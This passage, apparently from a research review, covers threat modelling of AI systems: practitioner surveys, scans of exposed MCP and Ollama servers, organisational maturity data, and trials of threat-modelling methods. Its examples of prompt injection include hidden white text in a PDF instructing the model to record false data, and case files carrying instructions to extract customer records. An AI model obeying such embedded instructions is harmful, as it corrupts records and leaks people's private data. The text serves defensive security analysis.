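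A link between security experience and access to training data would have been even harder to find, because only about 18 people said that outsiders had this access. If the researchers coded this answer as yes or no, the correlation would be only about 0.48 even if all 18 had more security experience than everyone else. For the correlation to reach 0.29, respondents with open training data would need to have more security experience than those with closed data in about 80% of pairwise comparisons. That would be a much larger difference than any the 2022 survey found between groups.

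The paper also doesn't report how many respondents had worked in security, or for how long. If most had not, the survey had even less chance of finding an effect. About 14% of respondents, or around 37 people, worked in the cybersecurity industry, though not necessarily in security roles.

Grosse and colleagues print a dash in place of each correlation that was not significant. Publishing the values would have been more informative. A correlation of 0.01 would suggest that security knowledge makes little difference, since the true value would probably lie between about −0.13 and 0.15. With a correlation of 0.20, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.33. Without these values, the survey makes a strong relationship between security knowledge and access unlikely, but it is weak evidence that there is none.

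### Exposure and the people who decide on it

Even a precise result of zero would not show that security specialists and other practitioners think of the same threats, because nobody in this analysis named or rated a threat. Suppose two people work on products that sell predictions to customers, and only one has a background in security. Both would report that outsiders can submit queries and see outputs. The survey would record no difference between them, even if the specialist had a detailed plan for detecting customers who try to copy the model and the other had never heard of model stealing.

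One of the paper's key findings is that AI-security knowledge "does not influence the practical threat models of AI" in the sample. The paper uses "practical threat models" to mean the combinations of access that outsiders have, not the threats a team has considered.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on factors they did not analyse, such as a company's business model, the application or the industry. This is plausible but untested. The survey asked which industry each respondent worked in, but the researchers left industry out of the correlations.

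Respondents may also have no say in who gets access, in which case their security knowledge could hardly affect the decision. For example, a manager may promise a customer an API before an engineer joins the project. The survey asked how much respondents could influence the requirements for their training data, but not who decided on outsiders' access, and the analysis did not use the answers about influence.

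*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports several reasons behind such decisions, drawing on interviews with 20 teams that build AI agents and a survey of the developers of 86 agents in pilot or full use. Among the 67 agents whose developers identified the main users, 52% served a company's own employees, 40% served outside customers and the rest served other software. Some teams released an agent internally first because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby to catch them. Others let the agent read data but not change it, or gave it only the permissions of its user.

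These restrictions limit what an attacker can do, but security was often not the main reason for them. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that restrictions such as read-only access provided security as a side effect. A developer with no security training could therefore run a fairly closed system because the agent was unreliable, while a security specialist could work on a very open one because customers were paying for it.

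Respondents' knowledge could also distort the answers. The data engineer in the earlier interviews who thought that evasion required a break-in might well have reported that outsiders had no access, even though customers could submit inputs through an API. A security specialist would be more likely to count that API as access. If security knowledge both reduced real exposure and helped people notice it, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation between security knowledge and reported access. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the channels practitioners knew about, and that the real danger may be greater.

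### Language models and agents since 2023

Researchers can scan the internet for systems that respond to strangers, rather than rely on what practitioners know. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports tests of services that run on Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machines. In a sample of 384, about 75% of requests for a list of the installed models succeeded, as did about 57% of requests to generate text. Many of these services required no authentication.

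Agents add another kind of exposure because outsiders may be able to reach the agents' tools. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 remote MCP servers online. About 41% of them let anyone use their tools without logging in.

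Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one held more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had intended it as an internal service and left out authentication by mistake. If Grosse and colleagues had surveyed the server's developers, the developers would probably have said that outsiders had no access.

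The standard may have contributed to such mistakes. Its first version did not require authentication for remote servers, a requirement added only in March 2025. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these rapid changes help explain the uneven security they found. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common way to let one service act on a user's account without knowing the password, and found at least one flaw in every server. Developers who report that a system is "under access control" may therefore have added controls that don't work as intended.

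Another scan, *Exposed by Design* (2026), tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily open to everyone, since it can use a password or secret key instead. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The gap between the two may come from how each team found and selected its servers. About 42% of the servers in the later study disappeared within three days, so some were probably short-lived experiments.

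The number of exposed systems is also growing. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The most common product was n8n, which connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the credentials for them. A server can be visible online without being vulnerable, but about three quarters of the n8n servers whose version Censys could read had at least one critical flaw.

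Scans find only exposed systems, so they can't replace the survey. They don't show how many companies keep everything closed, or what training and experience the people in charge have. To test whether security knowledge reduces exposure, researchers would need to survey practitioners about their background and then, with permission, scan their systems to see what outsiders can reach.

Grosse and colleagues' categories also leave out an important way to attack an agent, which is to put a prompt injection in content it reads. Suppose a company gives its employees an email assistant like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues described. Outsiders can't query it, see its answers, alter its training data or obtain the model, so it would belong with the 25.1% of systems that allow no access. But anyone can email the company a prompt injection. Restricting an agent to employees, as many teams in Pan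 and colleagues' study did, doesn't prevent this.

Researchers who study attacks on agents now often assume an attacker with this little access. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 papers that stated what the attacker could reach. The attacker could only query the model in 51.9% of them and needed no access to it in 27.3%. The other 20.8% assumed full or partial knowledge of the system's internals. The limited-access assumptions are closer to the access that Grosse and colleagues found in companies, but Shahriar and colleagues point out that such attacks are also easier to study, since researchers don't need a model's parameters or training process to test them.

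## Organisational maturity in interviews and surveys of security teams

The two surveys by Grosse and colleagues measured AI maturity but not security maturity. Greater AI maturity was associated with more protective measures and less use of public data. The most detailed evidence on threat modelling in organisations with dedicated security teams comes from interviews in the Netherlands about software in general rather than AI. Newer and much larger surveys cover AI, but they mostly ask whether an organisation has a process for checking AI rather than what threats it finds.

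### Threat modelling in seven Dutch organisations

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security professionals from seven organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. They held ten interviews, three of them with two people. Each organisation had thousands of employees, and most of the organisations were in critical sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which advises such organisations, sponsored the study and supplied the contacts.

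A typical threat-modelling session included the development team, an architect and the product owner, who decides what the team works on next. Someone from the security team guided the discussion. Testers and operations staff seldom came, and managers often heard only the results. Two participants thought incident responders would be especially useful because they know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, but they rarely had time.

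Participants agreed that teams should model threats early and revisit the model regularly. In practice, most did it once, often for an application already in use, because security teams were still working through a backlog of high-risk systems. A design flaw discovered that late can be very hard to fix. In one of the exceptions, participants said that threat modelling while buying a product had later prevented a ransomware attack.

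Most of the organisations had introduced threat modelling only in the previous five or six years. Someone in the security team with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) usually introduced it. Security teams read about threat modelling and taught themselves as they went. One organisation instead hired an outside expert, whom a participant shadowed for three months. Security teams generally preferred persuading developers to forcing them, though some organisations required a threat model for certain sensitive or important applications.

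After a session, the development team was usually responsible for acting on the results. Whether it did so depended on the product owner's priorities, and the security team followed up only on some severe problems. Unfixed problems tended to turn up again in penetration tests.

A large organisation in a critical sector can therefore have a dedicated security team and still model threats quite informally. The study can't show whether organisations with more formal processes find different threats, because the researchers did not count threats or compare organisations by maturity. Most participants were also advocates of threat modelling, and the sample included no organisation that had tried it and abandoned it.

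### How many organisations check their AI tools

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* surveyed 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries between August and October 2025, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. About 64% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, with 40% reviewing their tools periodically and 24% only once.

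The total was 37% a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from a change in who answered, since the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents.

British figures are much lower. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. About 31% of the businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those businesses, 24% had security practices to manage AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Among charities that were using, adopting or actively considering AI, 27% had such practices.

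The 24% is a share of the businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, which made up about 31% of all businesses. About 21% of all businesses had adopted some AI tools. The share of adopters with security practices for AI was therefore at most 24% × 31/21, or about 35%, which assumes that every business with such practices was an adopter.

The difference between the two surveys is probably due largely to who answered them. The British sample represents businesses of all sizes, and more than half of the businesses interviewed were micro businesses, where the person in charge of cyber security was often the owner or chief executive. The Forum mostly surveyed senior executives, many of them full-time security leaders. It also asked about checks on AI tools before deployment, whereas the British question covered any practice for managing AI risks.

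IFF Research (2025) carried out an earlier telephone survey for DSIT in January and February 2024, and found that 64% of businesses were using at least one type of AI technology. The survey also found that 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks and 14% had not considered the cyber security of AI.

Neither British result shows whether larger businesses are more likely to check their AI tools. DSIT and the Home Office report that 45% of large businesses had adopted some AI tools, but they do not break down AI security practices by business size. Large businesses were well ahead on general security. For example, 72% had carried out a cyber security risk assessment in the past year, compared with 30% of all businesses. They may well be ahead on AI security too, but this survey is only indirect evidence of that.

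### Resilient organisations and the threats that worry them

The World Economic Forum's measure of cyber resilience is the closest thing to security maturity in these surveys. Respondents rated their own organisation's resilience as insufficient (17%), meeting minimum requirements (64%) or exceeding requirements (19%), and the Forum compared the first and last groups.

| Practice | High resilience | Insufficient resilience |
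|---|---|---|
| Assess the security of AI tools before deploying them | 83% | 39% |
| Review AI tools periodically | 71% | 20% |
| Involve security staff in purchasing | 76% | 53% |
| Assess suppliers' security | 74% | 48% |
| Have the skills to meet current security objectives | 78% | 15% |

The 44-percentage-point gap in checking AI tools is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If everyone answered the resilience question, the high group had about 150 respondents and the low group about 140, which gives a margin of error of about ten points on the difference.

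The gap is harder to interpret. The same person rated the organisation's resilience and reported its practices, so an optimistic respondent could have overstated both. Someone might also rate resilience highly because the organisation checks its tools. And an organisation with modest requirements can exceed them more easily than a bank with demanding ones.

The Forum also ranked the cyber risks that concerned each group most, which comes closer to measuring the threats they consider.

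| Rank | Insufficient resilience | Medium resilience | High resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ransomware | Ransomware | Supply chain disruption |
| 2 | Fraud and phishing | Fraud and phishing | Software vulnerabilities |
| 3 | Software vulnerabilities | Software vulnerabilities | Fraud and phishing |
| 4 | AI vulnerabilities | AI vulnerabilities | Ransomware |
| 5 | Supply chain disruption | Supply chain disruption | AI vulnerabilities |

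The most resilient organisations were thus the most likely to check their AI tools, but they ranked AI vulnerabilities lower than the other groups did. This doesn't mean they were less worried about AI, because AI vulnerabilities fell from fourth to fifth in their ranking only as supply chain disruption rose from fifth to first. All three groups ranked AI vulnerabilities below ransomware, fraud and software vulnerabilities. Rankings also don't measure how worried respondents were, so the high-resilience group could have been more worried about every risk on the list.

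The categories also overlap. The malicious LiteLLM package was an attack on AI software that reached its victims through a supplier, so a respondent could have counted it as a supply chain problem, a software vulnerability or an AI vulnerability. An organisation that closely monitors its suppliers might be better prepared for such an attack than one that ranks "AI" higher.

The difference over supply chains is still the best evidence here that security maturity is associated with different concerns. The Forum reasonably takes it to mean that more mature organisations increasingly recognise their dependence on partners, but organisations that have dealt with their own basic weaknesses may simply have less to fear from ransomware. Either way, respondents ranked broad risks and did not list the threats to a particular AI system.

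Concerns about AI also change quickly. In the 2026 edition of the Forum's survey, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI and 29% named attackers' growing capabilities, compared with 22% and 47% in the previous edition. The two samples differ, but researchers who surveyed a mature organisation one year and a less mature one the next could easily mistake such a change for an effect of maturity.

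### What maturity models measure

A maturity model rates how well developed an organisation's practices are. The Software Assurance Maturity Model, a general model from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes three levels for threat modelling. At the first, teams model threats as best they can with brainstorming, existing diagrams and simple checklists. At the second, the organisation standardises its training, methods and tools. At the third, it keeps improving the method and automates parts of it. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment adapts this model to AI systems.

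These levels describe how an organisation works, and a higher level doesn't guarantee a better list of threats. A company that gives every team the same training and STRIDE checklist could reach the second level for threat modelling and still miss prompt injection in every product, if nobody has updated the training to cover it. A first-level company could find it quickly if one of its developers had read about the attack.

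The step to automation is also uncertain. The people Verreydt and colleagues interviewed generally avoided specialised threat-modelling tools during sessions, except to draw simple diagrams, because the tools needed too much detail and their output was hard to interpret without security expertise. Automation can also lengthen a list of threats without helping a team work out which ones matter. One interviewee disliked the idea of a tool opening ten thousand tickets (requests for someone to fix a problem).

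The Machine Learning Security Maturity Model scores a machine-learning application on which of the suggested defences its developers have applied, according to *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025). Two teams that have applied the same defences would get the same score, even if one chose them after studying its attackers and the other copied them from a list. A team could also get a lower score for leaving out a defence with good reason, for example because no outsider can query its model.

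To show that higher maturity levels lead to better threat models, researchers would need an independent measure of threat model quality. Jedrzejewski and colleagues, who are developing a tool that uses language models to help write threat models, note that the field has no established metrics or agreed benchmark for this. Verreydt and colleagues cite experiments that count the threats people find and check their validity, but those experiments compare techniques, such as two versions of STRIDE, rather than organisations at different levels of maturity. It is therefore still an assumption that higher maturity leads organisations to find more threats, or more important ones.

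### From having a process to finding threats

The Dutch interviews suggest how a process could fail to improve an organisation's threat models. Some security teams did not have enough people to support every development team, so an organisation might not apply the process to its AI system. If it does, the session needs someone who understands the system, but the usual participants may not include whoever collects the training data or evaluates the model. A company could therefore follow its normal process and leave out the people who know most about poisoning or evasion.

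The facilitator's knowledge matters too. One participant in the study by Verreydt and colleagues thought that development teams could do threat modelling themselves after seeing it once, except for the "last 5%" that only security experts notice. For an AI system, that 5% may include attacks on the model, which many security specialists have never studied. If the facilitator hasn't studied them either, a mature process might lead every team to miss the same attacks.

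Training can narrow people's thinking in a similar way. Another participant found that teams given a worked example tended to repeat its threats and miss others. Someone also noticed that many people did not discuss who the attacker was. Participants valued going through the exercise more than producing a detailed document, partly because it taught developers to think about security. Developers could benefit in this way even if the resulting list of threats is poor, but a survey that covers only whether a process exists can't measure that benefit or the quality of the list.

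A process is also likely to help. Participants said architecture documents were often missing or out of date and that threat modelling forced teams to correct them. An accurate diagram of an AI system is more likely to include the training data, the outside supplier of the model and the tools an agent can use. Threat modelling sessions also bring together people who might otherwise never meet. For example, Mink and colleagues interviewed a banking manager who had never worked on a project with the security team.

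Organisations find it hard to check whether threat modelling works. One participant called its value "an article of faith". Another suggested comparing the threat model with the results of a penetration test to see what the team had missed. For an AI system, the testers would also have to try attacks on the AI model, or the comparison would miss the same threats as the original threat modelling session.

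### Size, budget, past incidents and regulation

Even if mature organisations did consider different threats, the cause could be something other than their processes, such as their size. In the Forum's survey, organisations with low revenue were twice as likely as those with high revenue to have insufficient resilience, and large organisations usually have more systems, suppliers and staff.

A rough calculation suggests that organisation size explains part, but not all, of the gap between resilience groups in checking AI tools. Suppose half of a sample is small and half is large, and small organisations are twice as likely to be in the lowest resilience group and half as likely to be in the highest. Two thirds of the lowest group would then be small, compared with one third of the highest. Even if every large organisation checked its AI tools and no small one did, the gap between the groups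 would be 33 points, less than the 44 the Forum found. If large organisations were 40 points more likely to check, a more realistic figure, size would account for about 13 points.

Budget and staffing are harder to separate from maturity, because an organisation needs money and people to run a mature process. The Forum found that 85% of organisations with insufficient resilience lacked the people and skills to meet their security objectives, compared with 22% of highly resilient ones. Lack of funds was a leading obstacle for 15% of large companies and 30% of all respondents. A well-funded company could find more threats because it employs better specialists, who might have found the same threats without a formal process.

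Past incidents can change both an organisation's processes and its fears. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years, so it can show what they do after an attack. Organisations that had suffered an incident with consequences were more likely to improve their adherence to five basic controls, such as firewalls and software updates, by their next interview. Those whose incidents had no consequences showed no clear change. The survey covers general security, not AI. The harmed organisations may also have had weaker controls to begin with, and so more room to improve.

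A serious attack can teach an organisation about a threat directly. After a supplier's software exposes its data, a company may start reviewing all its suppliers and rank supply chains as its top concern. A later survey would find both a mature process and heightened concern, although the process did not cause the concern. Maturity can also increase the number of incidents an organisation reports, since better monitoring detects more of them. In the breaches survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses, and DSIT and the Home Office suggest that smaller organisations may be missing some.

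Regulation could make organisations look more mature without improving their threat models. In the British interviews, organisations in heavily regulated fields such as healthcare were more likely to manage supplier risks formally. But several Dutch participants worried that compulsory threat modelling would become a box-ticking exercise, and one warned that under compliance requirements, developers "will just not write stuff down anymore". If so, a new rule could lead more organisations to report having a process while recording fewer threats.

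## A small company tries three threat-modelling methods

A threat-modelling method that lists attacks on models might make up for a session leader never having studied them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three such methods on a small company's software and asked seven of its developers to judge the results. The researchers applied the methods themselves, so the case shows what a method can offer a team, but not how security specialists and developers differ. A few other studies gave the same system to several people or teams, which better shows how much depends on the analyst.

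### The system and the methods

The company's system reads emails from customers and writes market reports for them. To do this, it checks for duplicate messages, processes attached PDF files and prepares the customer's records. The language models run on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service, and the company trains no models of its own. The data-flow diagram has 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties.

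According to the paper, three of the 10 processes use a language model, but the analysis covers four described as using one: handling PDFs, processing emails, preparing customer records and writing reports. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers examined only these four processes and the data flowing in and out of them, so the case can't show how well the methods cover the rest of the system.

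In June 2025 they searched a database of research papers for threat-modelling methods, narrowed 337 results to eight, and chose three suited to generative AI. All three date from 2024.

The AI-as-a-Service framework stays closest to STRIDE. An analyst draws a data-flow diagram, sorts its contents into four groups (data, model, environment and process), and looks up the threats and suggested defences for each group.

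*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", starts from the attacks. It provides a list of attacks taken from research and a general diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting data to running the finished model. The analyst removes from the diagram any steps that don't apply and checks which attacks threaten the remaining ones. The list includes prompt injection as an attack on inputs, alongside evasion and flooding the model with requests.

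*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a program designed for both specialists and people without much security training. The user first chooses what matters most, such as keeping customer data confidential, and then draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets. The program uses each symbol's label to look up threats in public catalogues, including ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. The user keeps the threats that seem relevant, and the program suggests defences against them.

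### Following a PDF through the three methods

Suppose a customer emails the company a PDF. The PDF process takes in the attachment and sends out a status message and metadata (information about the attachment). Any outsider can email a PDF, so the attachment is an obvious place for an attack. The researchers found four kinds of threat here.

| Threat | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
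|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | PDF process | PDF process |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | PDF process | Outgoing metadata | PDF process and outgoing metadata |
| Poisoning | PDF process and incoming attachment | PDF process and incoming attachment | Incoming attachment and outgoing metadata |
| Overloading the system | PDF process | PDF process | PDF process |

An attacker could carry out a prompt injection by writing an instruction in the PDF, perhaps in white text that employees wouldn't notice, telling the model to record false information. The researchers found this threat with every method except the AI-as-a-Service framework. With that framework they did find evasion, which would include an instruction hidden in a PDF, since they describe it as manipulating inputs from outside to change the model's behaviour or get round the intended processing.

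The researchers gave the framework credit for covering data poisoning, which it doesn't list separately, because an analyst could record it as tampering. If they had treated prompt injection as a form of evasion in the same way, all three methods would have covered it. The missing name still matters, because a developer who reads "evasion" may think of an input that the model misclassifies and never check whether a document could contain instructions that the model would follow.

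The methods' agreement on poisoning is also weaker than it looks, because the category overlaps with prompt injection. This company trains no models, so it has no training data to poison, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also use "poisoning" to mean feeding manipulated data into a process that relies on a language model. A PDF with false sales figures would count under that definition, and one with hidden instructions might too.

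### Comparison with the OWASP list

To score the methods, the researchers used OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in software built on language models.

| Risk | What it means | Methods that led the researchers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data or technical details | All three |
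| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A weakness comes from a supplier's model or software | None |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data or the model | All three |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | None |
| Excessive agency | The model has more access or freedom to act than it should | None |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals the developer's standing instructions to it | None |
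| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index that some systems use to look up documents | Did not apply to this system |
| Misinformation | People or software rely on false output | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up too much computing power | All three |

Of the nine risks that applied, ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn covered four each and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. The researchers rate ThreatFinderAI as the broadest, but it leads ADMIn only because it flagged more parts of the system. ThreatFinderAI linked a risk to a particular process or data flow 21 times, ADMIn 18 times and the AI-as-a-Service framework 15 times. These scores count only relevant threats, so a method that flagged everything would have come first. The researchers did not report how many irrelevant threats each method produced.

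Supply chains are an important omission for a company that gets its language models from a supplier. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues explain that none of the methods had specific symbols or threat lists for components such as third-party machine-learning libraries. The researchers' diagram of the system may also have contributed, since analysts easily overlook whatever a diagram leaves out. Von der Assen and colleagues tell ThreatFinderAI users to include data collection in the diagram even when a service provider does it, but the four processes in this case all belong to the company's own workflow.

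Excessive agency is hard to find with these methods because it is a design weakness that makes many attacks worse, and a list of attacks doesn't prompt anyone to look for it. To find it, an analyst would have to ask what the model has permission to do and who checks its work. A data-flow diagram shows where a report goes, but not whether an employee reads it first. The researchers recommend that future methods identify who is responsible for checking a model's output and where people might trust it too much.

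The paper barely explains why the methods missed leaked system prompts. One possible reason is that the earlier edition of the OWASP list did not include this risk, so methods from 2024 may have had less reason to cover it. That doesn't fully explain the result for ThreatFinderAI, because Jedrzejewski and colleagues report that ATLAS includes a technique for extracting these prompts. The program may have used an older copy of ATLAS, or the threat may have dropped out when the researchers selected threats or matched them to the OWASP list.

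### What the developers said

The seven developers read a report on the three methods, the threats found in their system and the comparison with the OWASP list. They then rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take.

ThreatFinderAI received the highest average rating on every point. ADMIn did worse than the other two at identifying relevant threats and at identifying threats the team would otherwise have missed. The researchers suggest that this was because one of its three categories, attacks on the model, mattered less to a company that doesn't develop models. The seven developers preferred the other two methods, which are organised around assets, although Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss had argued that such methods may not be the best choice for organisations that use AI software made by others.

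When asked which threats were most valuable to know about, the developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." To use such a method regularly, they wanted templates, a short training session, clear responsibility for the work and a connection to their existing task tracker.

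These answers are plausible, but they don't show what the developers would have found unaided. Nobody asked them to list threats before they read the report, whereas Bieringer and colleagues did ask this of the participants who drew their own systems. The effort ratings are even less reliable, because the developers had not used any of the methods. Three of the paper's authors also work at a company called CREATUM. If CREATUM supplied the system, which seems likely, the developers were rating a report their colleagues had helped produce.

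### Seven people without security training

In an earlier test of ThreatFinderAI, von der Assen and colleagues let people use it themselves. First, four experts worked together without the program to model the threats to a healthcare platform that stores clinical data and trains models on it. Two were conventional security specialists, one specialised in AI security and one had a background in data science. They relied on industry reports and research papers, and found 44 threats.

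Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, learned how the platform worked and modelled its threats with the program. None reported any security knowledge. Two had master's degrees in data science and practical experience with AI, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, one had studied pharmacy and one law.

The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one software graduate and the pharmacist. The pharmacist had little or no understanding of AI and had struggled to identify the platform's assets. Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that AI knowledge is an advantage, but the evidence is weak, because if four of the seven had succeeded at random, both data scientists would have been among them about 29% of the time.

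The program also made it easy to find all 44 of the experts' threats, because its catalogue of 96 included every one. A user who drew every asset and accepted every suggestion would miss none of the 44 but could end up with as many as 52 others, some of which might be real threats that the experts had overlooked. The paper does not report how many irrelevant threats each participant kept or how many relevant ones the other three missed. None of the seven tried the task without the program, so the test can't show how much it helped.

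A second trial, at a law firm, shows how much still depends on the user's judgement. The firm was considering using a language model to draft letters from customer records and case files. A cloud architect used ThreatFinderAI, which suggested six threats to the confidentiality of the data. After filtering, three remained: leaks through the model's input, leaks through its output, and theft from the customer database.

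The analysis treated the case files as less critical than the customer records because they came from another company. That ranking makes sense if theft is the only concern, but the model would also read the files, so an attacker could hide a prompt injection in one to extract customer data. A user who hasn't considered this could filter out the part of the system where the attack begins.

### STRIDE teams with similar training

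Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured missed and incorrect threats more carefully, although the system they used contained no AI. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science applied STRIDE in teams to a digital publishing system for newspapers. All had taken an introductory security course, and they received more training in threat modelling than the two hours most Microsoft practitioners reportedly had at the time.

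Two of the researchers checked the reports from the 10 teams in the first two years.

| Team | Correct threats | Missed threats | Incorrect threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct threats | 53 | 2 | 15 |
| Average of 10 teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 |
| Fewest correct threats | 8 | 52 | 7 |

On average, a team missed 64% of the threats, and 19% of the threats it reported were wrong. Four teams in the third year analysed a version with login and access controls. They did slightly worse, missing 69% of the threats, and 24% of those they reported were wrong.

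The researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in the students' catalogue, so having a good catalogue did not guarantee good results. The students seem to have been overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, especially for denial of service, where they missed the most threats. Their mistakes were most common in repudiation, where many of the threats they described were vague or unrealistic. They rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

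Teams with nearly the same education found between 13% and 96% of the threats, and neither the size of the diagram nor the hours they spent explained the difference. If one security specialist found more threats than one AI developer, that would therefore be almost no evidence of a difference between their professions.

### Judging threats and judging methods

Programs like ThreatFinderAI change the analyst's task from thinking of threats to deciding which suggested threats are real. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, tested the second skill by giving 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with invented ones. Some students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Adding a data-flow diagram did not significantly improve their ability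 to tell the two kinds of threat apart, though they considered it useful.

The experiment tested the effect of diagrams rather than training. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned a similar experiment with practitioners to test whether advice from a language model helps. Their experiment also compares the materials people receive, not their professional backgrounds.

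In *sAIfe*, Messas (2024) tested a simple threat-modelling method on its intended users. Twelve people, mostly software developers at a large multinational company, watched a 10-minute explanation and applied the method to part of a machine-learning application. Most finished in about 15 minutes, found the method easy, and rated the suggested threats as good or very good. In an earlier trial, two researchers with software development experience used a longer version on an application of their choice and were similarly positive.

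Messas did not measure how many threats the 12 developers missed or how many irrelevant ones they included. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study also thought their task was manageable, but they missed about two thirds of the threats. Favourable ratings show that developers might be willing to use sAIfe, but they do not show that developers would produce good threat models with it.

### Building expertise into a tool

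These tools are appealing because security specialists are scarce. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want theirs to reduce the number of specialists a company needs for threat modelling. In an early trial, they described a simple application to ChatGPT and asked it for a threat model. Its reply left them to choose whether to analyse the whole system or one component, and which catalogue of threats to follow. A developer with no security background may not know how to choose, so the tool would have to make these choices or explain them.

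The people who build a tool can supply much of the knowledge in advance. *Auspex* (2025) describes a system at JPMorgan Chase that uses instructions to a language model to capture how experienced threat modellers work. Its designers tested it on eight real banking systems that the bank's experts had already analysed. They had to rely on expert feedback because the existing threat models were not standardised enough to serve as correct answers. Two teams could therefore build different tools by consulting different experts.

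A tool also has the limits of the method it automates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested STRIDE-GPT, which generates STRIDE threats automatically, on a standard for payments by AI agents. Its output fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 threats in the researchers' own catalogue. The catalogue came from a framework that focuses on agents and their interactions, so STRIDE was likely to miss some of its threats. The count also depends on a language model's judgement of which threats matched.

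People using STRIDE without a tool can have the same problem. Adam Shostack, who used to lead threat modelling at Microsoft, writes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that analysts using STRIDE would probably need special training to discover attacks that slightly alter a model's input. With a tool that lists evasion, they would at least see such attacks listed, but the data engineer who thought evasion required a break-in could still have dismissed it as irrelevant.

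These tools are therefore most likely to help people who understand their system but don't know the names of the attacks. They are less able to replace someone who can recognise a threat that isn't on the list, or explain why a listed one doesn't apply. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study seem to have needed an introduction to the attacks, since prompt injection surprised at least one of them but was easy to understand once the report described it.

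### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares security specialists with AI developers on the same AI system. The ThreatFinderAI test comes closest, because people from both backgrounds modelled the healthcare platform. But the four experts worked as one group, so the results don't show which contributions came from the security specialists and which from the data scientist. The other data scientists used the program, so any difference between their results and the experts' could come from either the program or their knowledge.

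A better test would give both kinds of specialist the same system and have half of each group use a tool, but it would need many participants. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the share of threats a team found had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If the spread were similar for AI systems, detecting a 20-point difference four times in five would take about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25²/20², or 25 teams on each side. With four people per team, that is 200 participants, not counting any extra needed to test the tool separately.

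The researchers would also need a fair list of correct answers. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) points out that experts who write such lists may disagree or miss threats, and instead tests tools on applications with deliberate vulnerabilities. This would avoid relying entirely on experts' opinions, but the choice of vulnerabilities could still favour one side, just as which threats were counted decided the ranking in the fraud-detector example.

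## Agent developers at IBM and security operations staff on AI risks

Two interview studies, one for each profession, covered current AI systems, but neither compared the professions. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build AI agents at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Both groups talked mostly about malfunctions. Many of the security staff also brought up attacks on language models without being asked, and the developers gave the highest priority to agents leaking confidential information.

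### How the IBM developers ranked risks

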